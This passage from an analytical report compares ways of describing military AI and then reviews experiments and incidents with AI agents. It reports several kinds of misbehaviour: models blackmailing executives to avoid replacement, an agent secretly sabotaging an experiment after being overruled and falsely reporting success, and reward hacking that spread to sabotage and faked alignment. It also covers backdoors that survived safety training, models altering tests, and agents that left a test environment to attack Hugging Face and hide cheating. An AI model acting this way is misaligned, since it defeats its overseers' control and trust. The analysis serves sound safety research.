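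Calling military AI a tool also keeps attention on how people might misuse it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, a rule about what combatants may attack. If a commander orders the planner to cut off a hospital's fuel, an investigator should start with the commander.

Defenders of the word "tool" can also point out that tools have always done things their owners didn't want. A land mine, for example, can kill the soldiers who laid it if they retreat across it. People call a mine a tool and still know this can happen, so the word doesn't stop them from expecting it.

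This objection is partly right. The pressure plate is a proxy for "enemy soldier", and it matches only when the person stepping on it is an enemy. Armies have managed that bad proxy for generations without talking about goals, by mapping minefields, fencing them and fitting some mines with timers that disarm them. Wood and colleagues count mines as autonomous weapons because they attack without any human input at the time. Crootof doesn't, because a simple mine selects nothing and "responds predictably to a preset trigger". On either view, these precautions work because a mine does nothing to get round them. The fuel planner, however, orders the fuel back when an officer sends it away, so it would work around a precaution that would be enough for a mine. People who think of military AI as a tool may well expect harm from a bad trigger, but they have less reason to expect a system to work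 around their precautions.

### Electricity and "normal technology"

Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity". Kahn (2025) makes the best military case for this comparison in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Kahn describes a progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped a bombardier work out when to release, through laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs to software that recognises targets. At each step, more of the work moved from the operator to the machine. The comparison explains why AI is used in so many parts of an armed force at once, and why people come to depend on it.

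Kahn calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. Kahn stresses the danger of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Adding a human doesn't necessarily help. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

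An officer who takes this view would ask whether the supply staff have stopped checking the planner's figures, and whether they could still plan by hand if the network failed. The officer might well discover the 200 tonnes by asking the first question. But excessive trust does harm only when the plan is bad, and the comparison with electricity doesn't help explain why a plan is bad, because electricity has no objective. It powers a field hospital's lights and an interrogator's lamp equally well, so every purpose has to come from the people and appliances that use it.

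Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of AI as an ordinary technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to build applications and reorganise around them. They favour familiar safety methods. Two that would help with the fuel planner are giving each system only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit.

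They do discuss misalignment. They define a misaligned system as one that works as designed or commanded, but whose design or command failed to capture what people intended. This definition covers the patrol drone that earned points for shadowing a ferry, but not the program that ran past the coin, which learned a different goal even though its reward was right.

They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative mainly because organisations hand over important decisions gradually. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. This is a good argument about systems that take orders too literally, since the fault appears on the first errand. It is weaker for a system whose wrong goal produces the right behaviour on every small errand.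 The patrol drone would pass each trial until the fishing boats switched off their transponders, and a navy might give it more responsibility after each success.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", so citing their essay as reassurance about weapons goes beyond what it claims. Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, explains in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that the exclusion matters because hardly anyone outside can check when a classified system recommends a bad target, whereas a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation. The people harmed by a bad target are often civilians in another country. Sullivan adds that the Pentagon's AI strategy declares that "speed wins" and puts the funding of exercises under review if they don't make meaningful use of AI.

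Kahn is more hopeful, arguing that armed forces could become better than industry at managing AI because they control their own users through training, doctrine and testing more closely than most companies can. This is compatible with Sullivan's view, which concerns what armed forces have an incentive to do rather than what they are able to do. But the argument from small errands depends on the incentive, because an organisation that rewards quick adoption has less reason to spend a year on errands first.

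The forum essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* separately objects that AI could arrive gradually at first and still differ in kind from earlier technologies. The fuel planner is a small example, since it could spread through an army as slowly as the telephone did and still refill the depot.

### The dogs under the tanks

An animal trainer controls when the animal eats but not what it learns from being fed. The best-known military example is the Soviet anti-tank dog of the Second World War, which carried explosives under a tank and died in the blast. We Are The Mighty's *How anti-tank dogs helped advance Soviet forces* repeats the popular story that the dogs were trained with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, and in battle followed the familiar smell to Soviet tanks instead of German ones, which ran on petrol. If true, this would be a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because the dogs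 had learned to seek the smell that led to food in training, not enemy tanks.

The evidence for the smell explanation is poor. Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014) translates a Soviet engineer's report of July 1941 on trials over the previous two years. In one trial, a dog blew up an MS-1, an obsolete petrol tank. In all the others, dogs with dummy packs dived under a moving tank "without fail". The post concludes that the army trained its dogs on old petrol tanks, so they would not have learned to look for diesel. But the report names only the tank that the dog blew up, not the ones the dog school used for daily training, so it weakens the explanation without disproving it.

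*The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) compares German accounts with Soviet archives. Trainers fed the dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that hunger would drive them under enemy vehicles. There, a lever on the dog's back would strike the hull and set off the charge. A report dated 16 October 1941, for which the literature gives no surviving archive reference, describes one unit's dogs. Most turned back at once and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, with six accidents. Nine ran about the field looking for shelter from the shellfire. Perhaps four exploded near German tanks, but there is no proof that they destroyed any.

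Some dogs probably did endanger Soviet tanks. The German general Erhard Raus wrote of reports that dogs fleeing German fire had several times sheltered under Soviet tanks, which then blew up. Raus was an enemy relaying secondhand accounts, but a Soviet document from about March 1943 also warns that the dogs endangered the army's own armour, and forbids their use in joint operations with it.

There is no mention of fuel in this evidence, and the dogs didn't need a special smell to choose the wrong tank, because a dog that had learned "food is under tanks" had no reason to prefer German ones. Fear is another possible explanation, since a frightened dog might run to any low shelter it knew. Most of the failures in the October report were breakdowns under fire, in which the dogs had lost the behaviour altogether. The dogs are therefore a weaker example of a competently pursued wrong goal than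 the coin game, where researchers could move the coin and watch what happened.

The army apparently could not reliably control how long these dogs' training lasted, a less famous detail that may be more useful to someone buying a trained system. The document from March 1943 says that dogs lost their anti-tank habits without regular practice, and recommends releasing them under a moving vehicle at least twice a week. Yet when the army retrained many of the dogs to find mines from October 1943, some reportedly kept those habits until the end of the war.

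An officer who compares the fuel planner to an animal would ask what earned it a reward and under what conditions. Those questions lead quickly to the shortage. The remedies are to vary the training and, as the Soviet army did with its dogs, to keep the system away from places where the wrong habit would do the most damage. But dog trainers know before they start that a dog gets hungry and fears explosions, and they can usually see when it is frightened. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new neural network. A dog also has only a few ways to reach food, whereas a language-model agent can write to other units, alter records and read the order meant to restrain it.

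### A subordinate who may misread an order

Officers can easily think of AI as a subordinate, because they spend their careers getting other people to carry out their intentions. Nichols recommends the comparison, and Hudson Institute's *Treat AI as Intelligence, Not Technology* extends it to recruiting, training and leadership. Much military training still follows the industrial idea that troops perform well because they repeat clearly defined tasks. According to the essay, however, different people learn best in different ways, and so do machines.

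A good commander explains the purpose of an order, asks subordinates to restate it in their own words, and gives more freedom to those who have used it well. Commanders also expect some orders to go wrong. An officer who treated the planner as a supply sergeant might ask how it interpreted "keep the depot ready," and if the planner is a language model, its answer could be useful.

The trouble is that the officer and the sergeant already share so much. The sergeant knows that fuel exists to move vehicles and that a full depot behind a defeated division is worthless. A language model can probably explain this too, since it was trained on text about logistics, but that doesn't guarantee that the purpose will guide its decisions. An AI planner could write an excellent summary of the commander's intent and still hold back fuel from the next delivery.

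Discipline is harder to apply to the planner. The threat of a court martial deters a sergeant who cares about freedom, pay and reputation. Retraining the planner changes its behaviour afterwards, but nobody can count on the prospect of retraining to deter it beforehand. Crootof makes a similar point about law, which regulates combatants through training and accountability but weapons through design. Treating the planner as a combatant or a sergeant can lead people to neglect design options. For example, Crootof notes that an operator can take real-time control of an autonomous weapon by switching it to a semi-autonomous mode, which no officer can do to a soldier.

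Describing the AI as a subordinate also encourages officers to look for defiance, but the hoarding planner never refuses an order. It files its reports on time and sends forward whatever an officer specifically tells it to send. Three good years earn a sergeant some trust for the fourth, because people's characters are fairly stable from one posting to the next, but the same record in peacetime is much weaker evidence of what the planner will do in a war.

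### A contractor with other interests

Economists study a related problem with the *principal-agent model*. A principal hires an agent to do a job, but the agent has their own interests and the principal can't see everything the agent does. "Agent" means more here than in the agent framing, which requires only that a system selects actions to reach goals.

Suppose an army hires a contractor to search a road for mines every night before a convoy uses it. A careful search costs the contractor $5,000 in wages and equipment, and 90% of convoys then get through. A quick drive along the road costs $1,000, and only 50% get through. The army can't watch the search. It sees only whether the convoy arrives, and some convoys are lost even after a careful search.

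| What the contractor does | Convoys that get through | Profit from a flat fee of $10,000 | Average profit from $12,000 paid only if the convoy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search | 90% | $5,000 | 0.9 × $12,000 − $5,000 = $5,800 |
| Quick drive | 50% | $9,000 | 0.5 × $12,000 − $1,000 = $5,000 |

With the flat fee, the contractor makes $4,000 more by driving quickly. Economists call this *hidden action*. Nothing has broken, and the contractor understood the order. The payment by results makes care the better choice, as would any amount above $10,000, because care raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points and costs an extra $4,000. The army's average bill rises only from $10,000 to $10,800. The army could instead keep the flat fee and inspect one night in five, but the fine for a quick drive would have to exceed $20,000.

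The army might instead pay for each mine the contractor brings in, which is easier to measure. The contractor could then search the roads with the most mines and ignore the roads that convoys use, or buy old mines from a farmer. Economists have long known that proxies can cause this sort of problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who has outsourced the writing of software knows that stating exactly what one wants is a surprisingly large part of the work, and they expect the same with AI.

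An officer with this comparison in mind would check the planner's work even when its report was tidy. The officer would ask what the planner gains from a full depot, inspect some deliveries without warning, and have someone else count the fuel. The comparison is useful here because it leads people to expect competent work towards the wrong goal.

The comparison to contracts doesn't extend to payoffs. The army could calculate the right payment because it knew that the contractor wanted money and what a search cost. Nobody knows the planner's payoffs in this way, because its objective is what the officer is trying to find out. Reward in training also differs from a wage. A bonus leaves a contractor's interests unchanged, whereas training changes the system itself, and once training ends the planner usually receives no reward that an officer could raise or withhold. Ordinary contracts also depend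 on the contractor being able to turn the job down and to worry about losing the next one.

In other respects, the army can check the planner more easily than the contractor. It can log every step the planner takes and run copies of it through the same invented shortage a thousand times. This lets the army observe the planner's actions, but the planner's objective is still hidden. Economists have a closer model for this problem, called *hidden information*. An insurer can't tell careful drivers from reckless ones when they apply, but it can offer a cheaper policy under which drivers pay more of the cost of any accident. Careful drivers are more likely to choose it. Testers do something similar when they create a situation in which two possible goals lead to different actions.

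The principal-agent model can also cover an agent with two principals, which is common when armed forces buy a commercial product. Sullivan describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk in February 2026 over the limits the company had set on military use of its AI model. The two sides disagreed openly about contract terms that both could read, whereas the planner's preference for a full depot is not written in any contract.

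### An optimiser that does too well

On this description, an AI system does whatever raises a score, and the danger is that it will do so in ways nobody intended. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares AI agents to a genie who grants exactly what someone asked for. Its examples include a video site that promoted controversy because controversy kept people watching, and military simulations in which drones might disable communication links that obstruct them. The article gives no source for the simulations, which closely resemble one that the Air Force never ran, Hamilton's story of the drone that attacked its operator's communication tower.

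The description leads an officer to examine how the planner was scored. If the developers rewarded it for every day the depot didn't run dry, that is enough to explain the hoard. The remedy is to reward deliveries to the front and to check the results separately from the points. The description also prepares people for surprises, because a strong optimiser will find solutions that its designers never considered. Armed forces have sometimes wanted such solutions. In 2020 DARPA launched Gamebreaker, which, as Wood and colleagues describe, used AI to find imbalances in commercial war games and exploit their rules. A program that can play millions of games may find a strategy that no commander would think of, and for the same reason it may find a fault in the scoring.

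But Brookings describes its cases as the perfect execution of programmed objectives, and a system can learn an objective that differs from the programmed one. The program that ran past the coin learned the wrong goal even though its score was correct. An officer who found nothing wrong with the planner's reward might conclude that the planner's goal was also right, and stop checking.

Describing an AI as an optimiser can also exaggerate how relentlessly it pursues its goal. A pure optimiser would take any shortcut that helped, but the language models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested usually declined the forbidden shortcut, even when the official route was blocked. Someone who expected relentless maximisers and saw this restraint might dismiss the runs in which the models took it as exceptions.

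### The six descriptions compared

| Description | Where the objective comes from | Failure to expect | Remedy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user's order | Breakdown or misuse | Repair, test, train the user | A system that works well towards another end |
| Electricity | Nowhere in the technology, only its users | Dependence, overtrust, outages | Backups, checks, gradual adoption | Any objective inside the system |
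| Trained animal | Rewards and the conditions of training | A learned cue leads to the wrong target | Vary the training, keep it away from friendly forces | Skill with language and plans, and how little anyone knows of its nature |
| Subordinate | Orders, plus personal motives | Misread orders, disobedience | Explain intent, supervise, discipline | Lack of shared understanding and of fear of punishment |
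| Hired agent | Interests that predate the contract | Hidden action behind a good report | Inspect, pay for results, use a second supplier | Training creates the interests, and nobody can list them |
| Optimiser of a score | The programmed reward | A high score without the intended result | Correct the score, measure the real task separately | A wrong goal learned from a correct score |

Comparisons with an animal, a contractor and an optimiser all lead people to expect that a military AI's goals may diverge, but for different reasons. The animal comparison best explains how a trained system acquires a wrong objective, and the contractor comparison gives the best reason to distrust a report that mentions no problems. The comparison with a subordinate almost leads people to expect divergence, but officers would tend to look for a mistake or a refusal, and a system competently pursuing the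 wrong goal would show neither.

An officer can use different descriptions for different purposes. Crootof points out that it may make sense to treat a self-driving truck as a vehicle for questions about speed limits, and as a driver or an employee when deciding who pays after an accident. But Crootof also faults the comparisons for encouraging people to imagine a single body, when an autonomous system may be a piece of malware or a network of sensors and robots. The fuel planner, for instance, might be several programs, and its tendency to hoard might arise only from how they work together.

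### Tool, coach or enforcer

In *Military AI*, an article for War on the Rocks, Probasco and Jang (2025) propose a scheme that describes military AI as more than a tool. They begin with the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, in which American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to try to stop them. Probasco and Jang ask what a drone should do in his place.

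They classify an AI by how much discretion it has over goals and by whether people can ignore it. An alarm clock that rings at seven is a tool. One that recommends finding a job with a later start is a coach, because it weighs one goal against another. The drone would be a coach if it warned the soldiers that they were firing on civilians and left the decision to them, and an enforcer if it threatened to shoot unless they stopped. Some cases fall in between, such as a drone that reports the officer to headquarters for ignoring its warning.

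The coach comes closest to allowing for a learned objective, since it ranks goals such as destroying the enemy and protecting civilians. But Probasco and Jang treat the AI's role and discretion as choices for designers and commanders, and don't consider that training might produce priorities nobody chose. Suppose the developers reward the drone in exercises whenever soldiers stop firing after a warning. If the exercises include warnings only when civilians are present, the drone may learn to stop soldiers from firing whether or not civilians are present. In battle, it would interrupt soldiers who were defending themselves. A coach or an enforcer could learn this same objective.

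A tool, as the scheme defines it, could also have a learned objective. The fuel planner has a narrow task and no authority to weigh the aims of the war, yet it hoards fuel. How much discretion a system has therefore doesn't determine whether it has a learned objective. The scheme still helps estimate how much damage a wrong goal could do, because soldiers can ignore a coach that pursues one but can't ignore an enforcer.

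Probasco and Jang also ask whether people would follow the same system more readily if it were labeled an "expert advisor" instead of a "support tool". They leave the question open. It applies to the comparison of all six descriptions, because a description can imply a certain kind of failure without leading anyone to check for it.

### Should people stop saying "AI"?

Wood and colleagues would object to comparing descriptions of "military AI", because this treats different systems as one thing. Their survey of military systems supports the objection. Clearview's face recognition raises worries about false matches and ethnic bias. Primer's software, which transcribes and summarises intercepted speech, is more likely to misunderstand a local expression. A program that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may learn too little from the worst failures, because the data was lost with the aircraft.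 Since a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another, they want writers to name the type of system and its use. They accept that law may need the broad term to define what a rule covers.

A warning that "AI" may pursue the wrong objectives is too broad. A wrong learned objective could do very little damage in GAMECHANGER, which the Pentagon uses to search policy documents, but a great deal in an agent that plans deliveries for months. As a compromise, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a category of weapons defined by the role machine learning plays in targeting, advising or deciding. This category is narrower than "AI" and still covers systems that need similar rules. But machine learning can play the same role in two systems when only one of them finds new ways to reach its goal, so a tester would have to check for that as well.

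Sorting systems by their use can also hide a problem that several uses share. Wood and colleagues list 11 military capabilities in a table, with the technical and ethical challenges of each. The challenges include biased data, unreliable outputs and mistaken targets. None describes a system competently pursuing the wrong objective, although "metricization of strategy" comes close. This may be partly because they adopt a definition of AI as a system that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", which leaves out objectives that nobody defined. Yet they also warn that reinforcement learning can produce unpredictable strategies, and they report that it has been used in war games and in software that flew a Gripen fighter. A navy worried about its patrol drone could learn from either case, even though the three systems do different jobs.

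They end with a template in which policy writers state how developers designed or trained a system, what it can do, which step of the work it performs and who controls it. A writer might describe the patrol drone as "a system trained by reinforcement learning that can detect and follow ships, used to search a strait under an operator who can recall it". That is far more informative than "AI", but it still wouldn't warn readers about the fishing boats. The template also needs an entry for what the training rewarded and which conditions never varied, which for the drone would include the transponders.

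## What have experiments and incidents with AI agents shown?

Suppose an army gives a supply-planning agent the same order on 100 simulated nights, and on 40 of them a battalion runs out of fuel. A reliability test would show a 40% failure rate, but the testers also need to know where the fuel went to judge whether the tool framing or the agent framing fits better. If the plan failed in a different way each time (a wrong grid reference, a delivery counted twice, a convoy sent a day late), the planner is unreliable, and the tool framing describes it well. If the fuel was nearly always still in the depot, the planner may be pursuing a goal other than supplying the battalion.

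A tester can express this as the chance that two failures picked at random ended the same way. If $q_i$ is the share of failures that ended in result $i$, that chance is

$$C=\sum_i q_i^2$$

If the fuel stayed in the depot in 36 of the 40 failures and the other four each went wrong in a different way, $C$ is $0.9^2+4\times0.025^2$, or about 0.81. If the failures were split evenly among eight kinds of mistake, $C$ is $8\times0.125^2$, or about 0.13. The failure rate is 40% in both cases, but consistent errors do more damage over a long task because they add up.

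A high $C$ doesn't prove that the planner has a wrong objective, because a single false belief can cause the same mistake every night. A planner whose map shows the only bridge as destroyed will leave the fuel where it is, even if it doesn't value a full depot. The tester should correct the map and run the nights again. A planner that was only mistaken will then deliver the fuel, while one that finds another reason to keep it probably has the wrong objective. The conclusion also depends on how the tester sorts the results, because "changed the order" and "cancelled the convoy" can look like two different mistakes even though both fill the depot.

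### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported experiments in which language models worked as agents inside fictional companies. Each model had a harmless assignment and could read and send email. The researchers then set up a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans, so that harmful behaviour was the only way to succeed or avoid replacement. In one scenario that CNAS describes, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and could use this to avoid being decommissioned. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. According to a summary of the paper, nearly all of the 16 models tested did something harmful of this kind.

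The models in these runs understood the emails and wrote threats that made sense, so a count of malfunctions would have missed the problem. But critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a model in real use was unlikely to meet so many strong cues at once. An inbox with both an affair and a shutdown notice resembles the start of a thriller, and a model trained on fiction might simply have continued the story. CNAS cites evidence that stories about misbehaving machines, such as the computer HAL 9000, contribute to misalignment when they appear in training data.

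The researchers also found that the model misbehaved more in runs where it stated that the situation was real than in runs where it stated that it was in a test. That counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. In later work, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time on some misalignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model also misbehaved more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The artificiality of a test is therefore a reason to question good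 results as well as bad ones.

CNAS replies to critics that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones. That is fair, but the blackmail experiments don't show how often such behaviour would occur in an office or a headquarters. As of June 2025, Anthropic had seen no evidence of this kind of misalignment in real deployments.

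In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one of their scenarios, a model worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove some of another model's capacity for introspection. The project lead had overruled the agent's objection to the project. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

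Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and did so secretly in 11. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it made the procedure ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though many did so openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

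Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of the 20 runs. It edited settings, replaced data or rewrote code, and each time the experiment didn't do what the team had ordered. The agent framing predicts this pattern well. Gemini suspected a test in 12 of the runs, but it secretly sabotaged 7 of those 12 and 4 of the other 8, and that difference is too small for suspicion to explain the behaviour.

In another scenario, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved inconsistently. It was assisting a fictional founder who was closing a company and had moved $35,000 of the company's money into a personal account. In one run, the model sent investors a misleading figure and removed the record of the payment, but refused to falsify the board's minutes. In a similar run, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and later warned the investors although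 the founder had told it to stop. It is hard to name one objective that the model pursued in all three runs, so a user would have more reason to expect inconsistency from it than a hidden plan.

Neither scenario is a sound basis for ranking the models. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they refined the sabotage scenario while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older Claude model. Twenty runs are also too few to measure a rate precisely, since a result of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

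### When cheating spreads

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments from Claude's development. They also tested it for other kinds of misconduct during training. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on all the misalignment tests got sharply worse. It sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its trainers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do either. These results make it seem too simple to say, as a supporter of the tool framing might, that a model which cheats is a faulty program with faulty tests and that engineers should fix both.

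In this study, a fault in one kind of task changed the model's behaviour in others in a recognisable direction, whereas a worn gearbox part doesn't make the radio give false reports. The study shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, it doesn't show how often a model would discover the cheats itself and go on to other misconduct.

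CNAS reports that standard safety training only partly repaired the model, which then behaved well on prompts like those in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. In a separate Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. If a defence ministry tested a planning agent only with questions and answers, the agent could therefore pass and still misbehave when it has files to change and a task to finish.

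Some of the evidence comes from more ordinary work. In conversations that OpenAI considered representative of real use, GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations or claimed to have taken actions it had not, while its own written reasoning contradicted the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests so that its code appeared to work, even after instructions not to. These lapses are much less dramatic than blackmail, but they happened without an invented scenario like the affair in the blackmail case. They also made the models look successful, as one would expect if training had sometimes rewarded the appearance of success.

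### Nuclear crises run by language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf language models in simulations of eight imaginary nations, each controlled by an AI agent. Each simulation started from one of three situations, including a neutral one and an invasion. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

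Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a newer study in 2026, with stronger models and a more careful design. On each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation and forecast what would happen before acting. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives the results of the 21 match-ups between three leading models. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76% (20 and 16 games, if each match-up was one game).

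This behaviour is consistent, but it could have several causes. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points to weaknesses of judgement. Models can invent facts and fail to notice that they lack important context, and in a crisis leaders often need to see the opponent's side or slow events down. A model that launched a weapon because it misread the other side's intentions would have the right objective but poor judgement. Better information or a better model might correct that error.

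Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training data. A model that learned from these texts could escalate without any preference for war. Payne suggests that escalation could also come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers.

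In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. When the AI players set their own agendas, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, and the demonstrations stopped. The researchers then gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

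This suggests that the order may be the problem. "Resolve the dispute on your terms" doesn't mention the survival of Red's cities, which any real government would take for granted. A model that used nuclear weapons to carry out the order would be treating a short instruction as everything its leaders wanted. In the report's terms, that would be misalignment even if the model had no preference for escalation, because the order was a poor proxy for what the leaders wanted.

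But League and Dawson ran each version of the game only a few times. If a version ended peacefully in all three of its runs, the true chance of nuclear war could still be as high as 63%, since three peaceful runs would then happen about 5% of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$). They also say that they can't separate the effect of the objective from other differences. Their players could make any move, while players in other studies chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the source of the objective and the way players choose their moves.

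More runs would not remove a model's bias. League and Dawson compare such bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the weight wrong however precisely it is measured by weighing the same steak a hundred times. They also played a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI in charge of France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. That behaviour is perfectly consistent by the measure $C$, but an AI trying to win would have responded to its changed position, and this one seems to have been copying historical events. Consistent behaviour is evidence of an objective only if it also adapts when circumstances change.

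*DoD's AI Balancing Act* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) objects that such experiments test models as they come from the developer, without the adjustments a responsible military user would make. In a study by the same researchers, telling a model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced escalation. They expect purpose-built systems with several layers of control to do better still.

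The objection is a good reason not to read these games as a forecast of nuclear war. It also makes it less likely that a persistent wrong objective explains the behaviour, since a sentence in the prompt was enough to change it. But someone has to know that the sentence is needed, and an officer who regards the model as a tool for finding the best way to win a border dispute may see no reason to add that the country must survive. The adjustment would also need testing before anyone relied on it, because a more cautious model might give up too easily when its government wanted it to stand firm.

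Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. That limit doesn't matter here, because the question is about models. However, the games don't show whether a model escalated because it had the wrong objective or because it used poor judgement, since the published results mostly record what the models did. To find out, researchers would have to correct a model's mistaken beliefs about its opponent and see whether it still escalated.

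### OpenAI's agents and the test score

The evidence no longer comes only from simulations. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems. Some of the agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, reports that the agents compromised parts of both companies' systems and that no human directed the individual steps.

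METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the AI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer on their test worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it as the designers intended, but the scorer might not accept such answers. They wanted to get credit for them, and they tried to conceal the cheating. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

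OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could solve cybersecurity problems, but the agents worked towards a passing mark, which was only a proxy for that skill. The patrol drone that shadowed a ferry also pursued a proxy, but it had only one way of doing so, while these agents adopted a long series of intermediate aims that all served the score. That pattern is very hard to explain as random malfunction. The 700 participants shouldn't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence, since they were copies of two models reading one another's messages.

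In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls the behaviour goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming seems the better term, because goal misgeneralisation implies that the training reward was right, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's was. OpenAI acknowledges that some opportunities for reward hacking remain in its training.

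The agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to work on problems that were nearly or perhaps completely impossible. The hardest 22% of the problems made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another, so a problem in this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. ExploitGym's designers had suspected that a few of the problems had no solution. Similarly, in a much milder experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official procedure was blocked. For military planners, the dangerous orders may be those that an AI can't carry out by legitimate means.

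OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. IST argues that outsiders need such prompts to tell whether a problem came from the model's behaviour or from badly specified limits. The prompts might show that OpenAI forgot to rule something out, but they are unlikely to show that it wanted an attack on another company. In a related case that IST mentions, an OpenAI model published its results on a public site despite an explicit instruction to post them only on an internal channel.

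In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chair Yoshua Bengio says three conditions came together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

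The agents had "goals of their own" only in the sense that OpenAI did not intend those goals, which is all that misalignment means here. They pursued a score that people had set up. METR examined their written reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Their behavior in these accounts can be explained without any ambition unrelated to the test.

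Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. OpenAI's oversight was poor, since the company didn't know for about a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Poor oversight explains why the agents could reach another company and why nobody stopped them, but to explain why they went there, an investigator needs to know what they were trying to achieve.

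### Anthropic's models and the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional target to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". According to their instructions, everything was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that built the tests.

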